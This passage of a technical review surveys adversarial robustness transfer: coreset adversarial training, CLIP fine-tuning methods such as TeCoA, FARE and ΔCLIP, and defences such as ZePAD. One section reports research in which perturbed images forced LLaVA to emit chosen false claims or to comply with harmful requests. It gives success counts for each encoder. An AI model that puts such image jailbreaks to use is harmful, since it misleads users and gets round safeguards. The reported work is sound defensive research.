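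$$S^{*}=\arg\min_{S\subseteq X,\;|S|=k|X|}\ L_{\text{RD}}\big(U;\ \theta-\eta\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{ACL}}(S;\theta)\big)$$

X is the unlabelled training set, U is a small unlabelled validation set, k is the share of images to keep and η is the size of the step. Trying every subset is impossible, so RCS builds one up greedily:

1. It divides the training set into batches, attacks them with a short version of PGD, and computes each batch's gradient for the last few layers.
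2. It computes the gradient of the divergence on the validation images.
3. It picks the batch whose gradient has the largest dot product with the validation gradient, since a step on that batch should lower the divergence most.
4. It takes that step on a temporary copy of the network, then returns to step 2 until the subset is large enough.

Suppose the validation gradient is (1, 2) and three batches have gradients (2, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The dot products are 4, 2 and −1, so RCS picks the first batch. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for this greedy search, but it applies to an objective with a constant added for every chosen image. That constant can be far larger than the divergence, so the experiments are better evidence than the proof.

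On CIFAR-10, the network trains on the whole dataset for 100 epochs, then only on the coreset for the remaining 900, with RCS choosing a new coreset every 20 epochs. RCS differs from subset adversarial training in two ways. It attacks every image, both in the first 100 epochs and whenever it chooses a new coreset. It also drops images outside the coreset from training instead of using them as clean examples.

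The table gives results for a ResNet-18 backbone with a linear head trained on clean images. Both the backbone and the head were trained on CIFAR-10. Robust accuracy (%) is accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Share of images kept | Random choice | RCS | Hours with RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.96 | 32.49 | 7.6 |
| 10% | 27.19 | 34.30 | 9.3 |
| 20% | 29.87 | 37.21 | 13.0 |
| 100% | 39.19 | 39.19 | 42.8 |

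Keeping a fifth of the images preserved 95% of the robust accuracy and made training 3.3 times faster. The first 100 epochs use all the images and take a tenth of the full training time, which keeps the speed-up below fivefold. Choosing the coresets took 1.2 hours longer than choosing images at random.

The result also depends on the number of epochs run on the whole dataset. When Xu and colleagues increased these from 100 to 300, robust accuracy with a 20% coreset rose from 37.21% to 39.01%, almost the same as with all the images, and training took 19.6 hours. So the experiment doesn't show that using only 20% of the images from the start would be enough.

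Robustness also carried over to other datasets. One test used a CIFAR-100 backbone and a head trained on attacked STL-10 images. Accuracy under the most damaging of four attacks was 24.60% with all the source images, 25.62% with a 10% coreset and 22.69% with a random 10%. For DynACL, a version of ACL that gradually weakens the random alterations to the images, the figures were 26.76%, 25.99% and 21.44%.

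Running ACL with a single-step attack on all the CIFAR-10 images took 21.7 hours, longer than RCS, and a head trained on clean images then had 0.00% robust accuracy. Single-step attacks worked for Losch and colleagues, but in supervised pretraining under an L2 budget, so the savings may not extend to contrastive learning or to L∞ attacks.

### Coresets on the full ImageNet

Xu and colleagues also ran ACL on all 1,000 classes of ImageNet with a 5% coreset. With a head trained on clean data, the model reached 22.45% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 14.55% on CIFAR-100, compared with 15.89% and 10.50% when the 5% was chosen at random. Ordinary contrastive pretraining gave 0.01% robust accuracy on both datasets and took longer, 147 hours compared with 112. Its clean accuracy was much higher, at 84.36% on CIFAR-10 compared with 70.02% for the coreset. ACL on the whole dataset would have taken too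 long, so there is no full-dataset result to compare these with.

Their supervised experiments do have one, and come closest to testing Losch's question on a larger source. They adversarially trained a Wide ResNet on labelled 32 × 32 ImageNet images and used RCS in the same way. For the target tasks, they trained either a linear head or the whole network on attacked images. The table gives robust accuracy (%) under PGD-20.

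| Images used in pretraining | Hours | CIFAR-10, frozen | CIFAR-10, full fine-tuning | CIFAR-100, frozen | CIFAR-100, full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, no attacks | 66.7 | 10.04 | 51.91 | 0.00 | 27.81 |
| Random 5% | 53.6 | 31.58 | 53.53 | 19.69 | 31.03 |
| RCS 5% | 68.6 | 44.44 | 56.87 | 27.95 | 33.74 |
| Random 20% | 103.4 | 39.62 | 56.46 | 24.19 | 33.58 |
| RCS 20% | 121.9 | 46.88 | 58.13 | 29.01 | 35.91 |
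| All, attacked | 341.7 | 50.89 | 59.68 | 32.08 | 35.64 |

With frozen backbones, training on a 20% coreset kept 92% of the robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 90% on CIFAR-100, and took about a third of the time. Training on a 5% coreset kept 87% on both and took hardly longer than standard training on the whole dataset. These percentages are close to Losch's, although training used no images outside the coreset after the early epochs.

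After full fine-tuning the differences look smaller, but the network with standard pretraining already reached 51.91% on CIFAR-10. Attacking every ImageNet image added 7.8 points, the 20% coreset added 6.2 (80% of the full gain), and the 5% coreset added 5.0. On CIFAR-100, the 20% coreset did as well as the whole dataset.

The comparison isn't perfectly matched, since Xu and colleagues downloaded the network pretrained entirely on attacked images from Hendrycks's group instead of training it themselves. All these heads were also trained on attacked images, and PGD-20 is a weaker attack than AutoAttack.

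Random choice did much worse here than in Losch's experiments, keeping 75% to 78% of the robust accuracy with a fifth of the images. Dropping the other images could explain part of this, because the network then learns only from the random subset. But the gaps seem too large for that to explain all of it. On CIFAR-10 itself, supervised training gave 49.46% robust accuracy with a 5% coreset and only 32.66% with a random 5%. RCS picks whole batches, and each batch is already a mixture of many images, so it's hard to see how choosing among them could add 17 points.

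One possible cause is that the random subset stayed the same, while RCS chose a new coreset every ten epochs in this experiment. The network would then have trained on the same 2,500 random images for 90 epochs and probably overfitted. Xu and colleagues describe random choice as a replacement for the selection step, which would mean a new draw each time, but they took the code from an existing library and don't say whether the subset changed. A baseline known to draw new images at every selection would show whether RCS chooses well or mainly benefits from variety.

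They also measured clean accuracy on new tasks, using a ResNet-50 adversarially trained on full-size ImageNet images. With a frozen backbone, attacking a 5% coreset gave 92.68% on CIFAR-10, compared with 93.53% from attacking every image and 78.84% from standard training. So robust backbones also seem to need few attacked images to improve clean accuracy. Pretraining with the coreset took 48.2 hours. A network that Wong's group had trained with single-step attacks on the whole dataset took 10.4 hours and reached 90.91%, which may be a better tradeoff.

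### Later work on choosing images

Nobody seems to have published a replication or larger version of Losch's transfer experiment in 2025 or 2026. Recent papers on attacking fewer images, including Ye et al. and Asante et al., measure robustness on the dataset used for training.

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026) reports adversarial training on 5,000 hard and 5,000 random CIFAR-10 images at an L∞ budget of about 4/255. Dropping the hard half after the learning rate fell improved robustness. This doesn't directly contradict Losch's results, because the hard images were removed from training completely and the dataset was only a fifth of the usual size. But it suggests that pretraining on only the hard images and discarding the rest could be a poor choice.

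## Can adversarial training wait until after ordinary pretraining?

Adversarial training can wait until after ordinary pretraining and still make an encoder much more robust on tasks it has never trained on. The best evidence comes from CLIP, which correctly classified about 32% of attacked images from 13 other datasets after two epochs of adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, up from 0%. Its accuracy on clean images from those datasets fell by 12 percentage points. Encoders that train on attacked images throughout pretraining have reached much higher robust accuracy, but they also differ in size, data and compute, so it isn't clear how much of their lead comes from training on more attacked images.

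An engineer could also start from a standard backbone and use adversarial training only on the target task's images. This usually gives less robustness than starting from a robust backbone, and it sometimes fails completely.

### How CLIP classifies an image

CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on about 400 million captioned images, using a contrastive loss that matches each image with its own caption.

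To classify an image with CLIP, an engineer writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and CLIP's text encoder turns each sentence into a feature vector. CLIP then picks the class whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's feature vector. Researchers call this zero-shot classification because it needs no training images from the new task.

Suppose a picture's similarity is 0.27 to the cat sentence and 0.22 to the dog sentence, so CLIP labels it "cat". An attack that shifts these similarities to 0.23 and 0.25 changes the label to "dog".

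The class sentences act as a linear head that was never trained on the target images. Zero-shot robust accuracy therefore measures only what the encoders provide, so it tests robustness transfer at least as strictly as training a head on clean images does.

### TeCoA: attacking the match between image and text

Mao and colleagues proposed the first well-known method for making CLIP's image encoder robust after pretraining, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training). It keeps the text encoder fixed and fine-tunes the image encoder on attacked, labelled ImageNet images. With s_k(z) for the cosine similarity between image z and the sentence for class k, the objective is

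$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{i}\ \max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ -\log\frac{e^{s_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_{k}e^{s_k(z)}}$$

Here φ is the image encoder. This is ordinary adversarial training with a fixed head made of ImageNet's 1,000 class sentences. The attacker lowers the image's similarity to the correct sentence relative to the others, and training raises it.

In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out that this loss considers only ImageNet's class sentences, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other sentence. For example, ImageNet doesn't distinguish between hundreds of car models, so nothing in the loss preserves the features that tell them apart.

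The loss also doesn't constrain the length of the feature vector, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. The encoder could double the length of an image's features without affecting zero-shot classification. But many systems built on CLIP use the features at their original length, so this change could make their output much worse.

### FARE: keeping the original features

Schlarmann and his co-authors' own method, FARE, uses neither labels nor text. It trains the encoder to give an attacked image the same features that the original CLIP encoder gives the clean one:

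$$L_{\text{FARE}}(\phi,x)=\max_{\|z-x\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\big\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacker changes the image to move the new encoder's features as far as possible from the original ones, and training moves them back. The attacker may also leave the image unchanged, so a low loss also means that the features of clean images have hardly changed. FARE resembles the second stage of DeACL, but it starts from CLIP and is meant to preserve CLIP's features closely enough that existing systems can use the new encoder without retraining.

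Schlarmann and colleagues prove that small changes in the features cause only small changes in the similarity to any sentence t:

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),t)-\cos(\phi_{\text{orig}}(x),t)\big|\ \le\ \frac{2}{\|\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|}\,\big\|\phi(x)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\|$$

If the original features have length 10 and the new ones are 0.5 away, no similarity can change by more than 0.1. The inequality holds for any two feature vectors, including those of an attacked image. If no permitted attack can move the new features more than 0.5 from the original clean features, then no permitted attack can change the predicted class when its original similarity was more than 0.2 above the runner-up's. Like the bound for linear heads, this also applies to classes that weren't used in the fine-tuning.

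In practice the loss can't reach zero. The original encoder's features probably depend partly on fragile patterns in the image, and a robust encoder cannot reproduce those features exactly while ignoring the patterns. This may be why FARE still loses some clean accuracy.

### Results on datasets outside the fine-tuning

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder with each method for two epochs on ImageNet, using PGD-10 at an L∞ budget of 2/255 or 4/255. They then measured zero-shot accuracy on 13 other datasets with the first two parts of AutoAttack, at 100 steps each. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

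| Encoder (training budget) | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA (2/255) | 80.2 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE (2/255) | 74.2 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA (4/255) | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE (4/255) | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

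TeCoA does better on ImageNet, whose labels it used in training, but FARE's clean accuracy on the other datasets is about 7 points higher. On those datasets, FARE loses 6.1 points of clean accuracy relative to the original CLIP when trained with the smaller perturbations and 12.0 with the larger ones, while TeCoA loses 13.1 and 18.9.

Robustness carried over well to the new datasets. With FARE at 4/255, 53% of the correct answers on the new datasets stayed correct under attack at 4/255, compared with 47% on ImageNet. With TeCoA, the share was 59% on both. The new datasets have fewer classes than ImageNet, which makes attacks harder, so these shares may slightly overstate the transfer.

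The averages also combine very different results from individual datasets. At 4/255, FARE's encoder had 74.4% robust accuracy on STL-10, whose classes are everyday animals and vehicles, but 12.7% on Stanford Cars and 2.6% on aircraft models. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, clean accuracy fell from 62.6% to 18.3%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet evidently does the most damage on datasets whose images or classes differ most from ImageNet's.

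One of the 13 datasets, PCAM, should probably not count toward the average. It contains microscope images of tissue in two classes, and FARE's encoder scored 50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack, about what a classifier would score by always giving the same answer. Without PCAM, the average at 4/255 is 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA, which reduces FARE's small lead at that budget to 0.1 percentage points. FARE still leads at 2/255 and in clean accuracy.

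The attacks in this literature are weaker than those in most CIFAR-10 studies. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) uses two common settings for training and testing CLIP: two-step PGD at 1/255 and ten-step PGD at 2/255. CLIP's scores under such attacks aren't comparable with results at 8/255.

Later methods are designed to preserve more of CLIP's general ability. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (2024) introduced one called PMG-AFT. As *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* explains, PMG-AFT adds two terms to TeCoA's loss that use the original CLIP as a guide. It fine-tunes on Tiny-ImageNet, which is even smaller than ImageNet.

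### How little data was attacked?

CLIP was pretrained on about 400 million captioned images. The adversarial training used ImageNet's training set of about 1.28 million images, or about 0.32% as many.

The share of computation is even smaller: adversarial fine-tuning adds about 0.2% to CLIP's original training, the same figure that Schlarmann and colleagues give. Two epochs on ImageNet, with ten attack steps and one weight update per image, take about 28 million forward and backward passes. CLIP's original training took 12.8 billion, from 32 epochs over 400 million pairs.

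The CLIP result shows that useful robustness doesn't require attacking a fixed share of a very large pretraining set, but it doesn't establish that attacking 30% of the set, as in Losch's experiments, is wasteful. Losch and colleagues compared their result with a backbone trained with attacks on every image, and there is no such comparison for this CLIP encoder. An encoder of the same size trained on 400 million attacked images might be far more robust. The CLIP encoder also trained on many more attacked images than Losch's 70,000 on ImageNet-200, so its robustness is compatible with the number of attacked images mattering more than the share.

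### Robust encoders inside larger systems

Vision-language models such as LLaVA pass CLIP's image features to a language model, which can describe the image or answer questions about it. Schlarmann and colleagues replaced LLaVA's image encoder with the fine-tuned ones and changed nothing else. None of LLaVA's other parts had been trained on attacked images, so any gain in robustness had to come from the encoder. This kind of evidence is missing for object detection and segmentation.

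They scored captions for COCO photographs with CIDEr, which measures how closely a caption matches those people wrote. With the original encoder, LLaVA scored 115.5 on clean images and 3.1 under attack at 4/255. With FARE trained at 4/255, it scored 102.4 on clean images and 40.9 under attack, and with TeCoA it scored 88.3 and 35.3. So robustness also transfers to a large and complicated head, though an attacker could still lower FARE's score by more than half.

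Forcing LLaVA to output one exact sentence was much harder. The researchers chose six sentences, including false claims about vaccines and advice to sell shares, and ran a 10,000-step attack on 25 images for each. Every attack succeeded with the original encoder at both 2/255 and 4/255, but none succeeded with the encoders trained at 4/255. A 500-step version of the attack succeeded much less often.

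The researchers also tested images designed to make LLaVA comply with harmful requests. Without an attack, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests when it used the original encoder and 13 when it used FARE. Attacks at 16/255 raised these numbers to 24 and 15, and attacks at 64/255 raised them to 36 and 23. The researchers call this test preliminary and warn that it might overestimate robustness, because attacks of this kind are still improving.

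### Attacking web-scale data

If attacking 0.3% as many images gives this much robustness, attacking all of them might give much more. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reduced the computation this takes with a two-stage method called AdvXL. Most of the training uses images shrunk to 112 × 112 pixels and a one-step attack. A shorter second stage uses 224 × 224 pixels and a three-step attack. Web images have captions instead of class labels, so the network learns to match attacked images with a fixed text encoder's output for their captions.

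The table shows how robustness grew with the data and the length of training. The last two columns give ImageNet accuracy in per cent, and "images seen" includes repeats in the first stage.

| Model | Data added to ImageNet | Images seen | Clean | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | None | 256 million | 74.8 | 54.7 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 256 million | 75.8 | 56.1 |
| ViT-L | ImageNet-21K | 789 million | 77.2 | 58.3 |
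| ViT-L | LAION-400M | 2.56 billion | 80.5 | 62.2 |
| ViT-H | DataComp-1B | 5.12 billion | 83.3 | 68.2 |

Only the first two rows isolate the effect of more varied data. They use the same model, amount of training and attacks, but the second uses a dataset of about 13 million images instead of 1.28 million. The larger dataset raised robust accuracy by 1.4 points, and training on it for longer added another 2.2.

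The biggest AdvXL model reached 71.0% under AutoAttack at 4/255, compared with 59.6% for the previous best model on ImageNet. But it also had five times as many weights, about a thousand times as many distinct training images and 12 times the compute, so the 11.4-point gain can't be attributed solely to adversarial training on more data.

These experiments also don't show whether adversarial training can wait, because every run attacked images from the start. A direct test would pretrain the same model on the same web images without attacks, then apply the second stage. The closest experiment to this varied the strength of the attacks. Wang and colleagues trained a smaller model only on ImageNet, with one, two or three attack steps in the first stage, and robust accuracy after the second stage was 52.5%, 52.6% and 52.5%, respectively.

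So strong attacks can wait until the end of training. The one-step model had 39.3% robust accuracy before the second stage, so the short final stage added 13 points. The experiment doesn't include a first stage with zero attack steps, so it doesn't show whether all attacks can wait. AdvXL's accuracies are for ImageNet, which was part of the training data, so they measure robustness on a familiar task rather than robustness transfer.

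### CLIP with attacks throughout pretraining

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did test transfer in *Double Visual Defense*. They trained a CLIP model, ΔCLIP, on attacked images from DataComp-1B, which contains about 1.3 billion captioned web images. The attack altered images to match the wrong captions, and the image encoder learned to match them to the right ones. As in AdvXL, the image size and the number of attack steps increased during training. The text encoder was trained beforehand on clean data and stayed fixed.

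They compared ΔCLIP with TeCoA and FARE encoders trained at 4/255. The table gives percentage zero-shot accuracy, first on clean images and then under attack at 4/255.

| Test set | FARE | TeCoA | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 70.8 / 35.4 | 74.9 / 42.5 | 74.8 / 60.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs) | 62.2 / 23.3 | 64.1 / 30.6 | 66.7 / 49.4 |
| ImageNet-A (unusually hard photographs) | 23.7 / 2.6 | 19.8 / 3.0 | 46.1 / 21.6 |
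| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 80.2 / 40.7 | 74.4 / 41.9 | 91.3 / 81.5 |
| ObjectNet (objects in odd positions) | 43.9 / 9.7 | 39.6 / 13.1 | 63.3 / 42.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 56.7 / 30.9 | 54.2 / 34.3 | 68.3 / 57.4 |

ΔCLIP is far more robust than TeCoA on every test set. It leads by 17.5 points on ImageNet, even though only TeCoA trained on ImageNet's labels. The gap is wider on most of the other sets, reaching 39.6 points on ImageNet-R.

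However, attacking more images is only one of many differences between the models:

| | TeCoA and FARE | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14, about twice as large |
| Final image size | 224 × 224 pixels | 336 × 336 pixels |
| Pretraining data | 400 million pairs, no attacks | About 1.3 billion pairs, attacked |
| Attacked data | ImageNet, two epochs | All pretraining images |
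| Captions | Original | Half original, half machine-written |
| Additional training task | None | Writing captions |

The size of the encoder probably explains only a small part of the lead. In the AdvXL experiments, moving from ViT-L to ViT-H added 0.2 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet and 2.2 on ImageNet-21K. The other possible causes are the larger dataset, the better captions, the extra captioning task, the higher resolution and the much longer adversarial training. In early experiments, Wang and colleagues found that the captioning task improved both clean and robust accuracy.

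They argue that quick fine-tuning on a small dataset such as ImageNet may overfit and reduce CLIP's ability to recognize anything else. The losses on EuroSAT and Stanford Cars fit this explanation. But adversarial fine-tuning doesn't have to be brief or use ImageNet. FARE needs no labels, so an engineer could run it on hundreds of millions of varied web images after standard pretraining. Nobody has compared ΔCLIP with an encoder of the same size that was pretrained on DataComp-1B without attacks and then adversarially fine-tuned at that scale. That comparison would separate the benefit of attacking more images from the benefit of attacking them early.

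The effect on clean accuracy is also hard to judge, because the comparison includes no standard encoder with ΔCLIP's architecture and data. Such an encoder might have done better than ΔCLIP on all six test sets. OpenAI's CLIP with 336-pixel images is slightly ahead on clean ImageNet, at 76.6% against 74.8%, and ΔCLIP is ahead on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. But on ImageNet-A, OpenAI's model reaches 77.5% and ΔCLIP only 46.1%. The paper's claim of robustness at "little-to-no cost in clean data performance" therefore seems too generous.

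*Robust-LLaVA* (2025) compares large-scale robust encoders with fine-tuned ones inside LLaVA. For one image, LLaVA described a man holding a book when it used FARE or a related encoder, Sim-CLIP, and a man holding a wine glass when it used the large-scale encoder. Such examples show how much the choice of encoder can change a caption, but not why. The encoders also differ in scale, so better captions from the larger one wouldn't show that attacks during pretraining were responsible.

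### Starting from a standard backbone on the target task

An engineer who needs a model for only one task can skip adversarial training on the general dataset and apply it to the target images alone. The backbone can then be any of the many standard models that are free to download.

Hua and colleagues argue against waiting. They tested methods that update only a small number of weights. When these methods started from a standard backbone, the resulting models were either not robust or much less robust than those built on an adversarially pretrained one, even with training on attacked target images. This makes sense, since updating so few weights leaves most of the backbone's fragile features in place.

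Their own method, Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI), is meant to get more out of a robust backbone. It first freezes the backbone and trains a linear head on attacked target images, then uses that head as the starting point for adversarial fine-tuning of the other weights. A head with random weights would send misleading updates into the backbone early in fine-tuning, which could damage robust features before the head had learned to use them.

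RoLI requires adversarial training twice, but the attacks can be simple. When Zhao and Bagchi replaced PGD with single-step FGSM in both stages, using full fine-tuning in the second, robust accuracy fell by only 0.08 points at a budget of 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255. Training with PGD had taken 4.2 times as long.

Full adversarial fine-tuning can change a standard backbone's fragile features, so starting from one is less of a handicap. In the ImageNet experiments by Xu's group, starting from a standard backbone instead of a fully adversarially trained one lowered robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by about eight points. But the outcome is less predictable on harder tasks. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) reports that adversarial fine-tuning from standard models can perform poorly even at small budgets. On difficult tasks or at large budgets, robustness can be so poor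 that the paper calls the result a transfer failure.

The paper traces the problem to the beginning of training, when the adversarial loss keeps the network from adapting to the new task. This is probably because an attacker can move a standard backbone's features almost anywhere. The attacked images then carry little information about their classes, so the network can reduce its loss more easily by making vague predictions than by learning the task.

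The proposed remedy, Epsilon-Scheduling, varies the perturbation budget during training instead of using the full budget throughout. A schedule might begin with almost no perturbation and increase it to 8/255, so that the network learns the task before it has to withstand the full attack. In tests with six pretrained models and five datasets, scheduling prevented the poor results and consistently improved the paper's measure of robustness. Scheduling therefore makes standard backbones more useful, but the tests don't show that they can match robust ones.

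Wang and colleagues saw an extreme case of the same problem with LLaVA. The model "completely crashed" when they trained it on attacked images with the original CLIP encoder, but the same training made it more robust with ΔCLIP. They take this as evidence for adversarial pretraining, though they don't report trying a gradual schedule with the original encoder. A FARE encoder, which needs no attacks during pretraining, might also have been robust enough to prevent the crash.

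Longer fine-tuning also sometimes closes the gap, as it did for segmentation on PASCAL VOC but not for object detection. A robust backbone therefore seems most valuable when compute or target images are scarce, though some standard backbones may never catch up.

### Protecting models built on public encoders

ZePAD, a 2026 defence from *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, also adds adversarial training after standard pretraining, but it assumes a weaker attacker. It combines three encoders. Two are public and were trained with different label-free methods, then adversarially fine-tuned. The third is trained locally on clean images only.

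Each encoder has its own classification head. The system weights their predictions by confidence, using the highest probability m that each head gives to any class:

$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

It then divides each c by the sum of all three to get the heads' weights. If the heads' highest probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are about 70%, 19% and 12%. The clean-trained encoder should be the most confident on ordinary images, while the other two should be more confident on attacked ones.

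In one test, the researchers took public encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, adversarially fine-tuned them once on that dataset, and then trained heads for other datasets. The attacker used the original public encoder to make perturbations of up to 10/255. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under this attack, both averaged over 11 encoders.

| Target dataset | Undefended | ZePAD |
|---|---|---|
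| STL-10 | 82.63 / 52.03 | 84.86 / 73.19 |
| Animals-10 | 88.52 / 54.22 | 92.13 / 73.94 |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 79.18 / 17.22 | 83.30 / 55.00 |
| ImageNet-20 | 63.09 / 33.15 | 65.33 / 51.34 |
| SVHN | 66.41 / 13.11 | 77.12 / 59.47 |

ZePAD improves clean accuracy on all five datasets, which is unusual for a defence. But it uses three encoders and the undefended system uses one, so accuracy would probably improve somewhat even without adversarial training. The extra encoders also make each prediction take about three times the computation.

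Much of the gain under attack also comes from combining encoders. For one public encoder, with Animals-10 as the target, accuracy under attack was 35.46% without a defence and 74.71% with ZePAD. Using all three encoders without adversarial fine-tuning gave 59.40%. So about 60% of the gain came from adding encoders that the attacker hadn't used to make the perturbations, but an attacker with full access to the final model could compute gradients through all three.

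These two attackers can get very different results. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with a FARE encoder trained at 2/255 on COCO images perturbed by up to 4/255. When they made the perturbations using LLaVA with the original CLIP encoder, the caption score was 115.5, so the attack did essentially no harm. When they attacked the FARE version directly, the score was 31.0. ZePAD's results in the table are useful to someone who expects attacks only through a public encoder, but they can't be compared with the white-box robust accuracies of adversarially trained backbones. The ZePAD paper reports white-box tests in an appendix.
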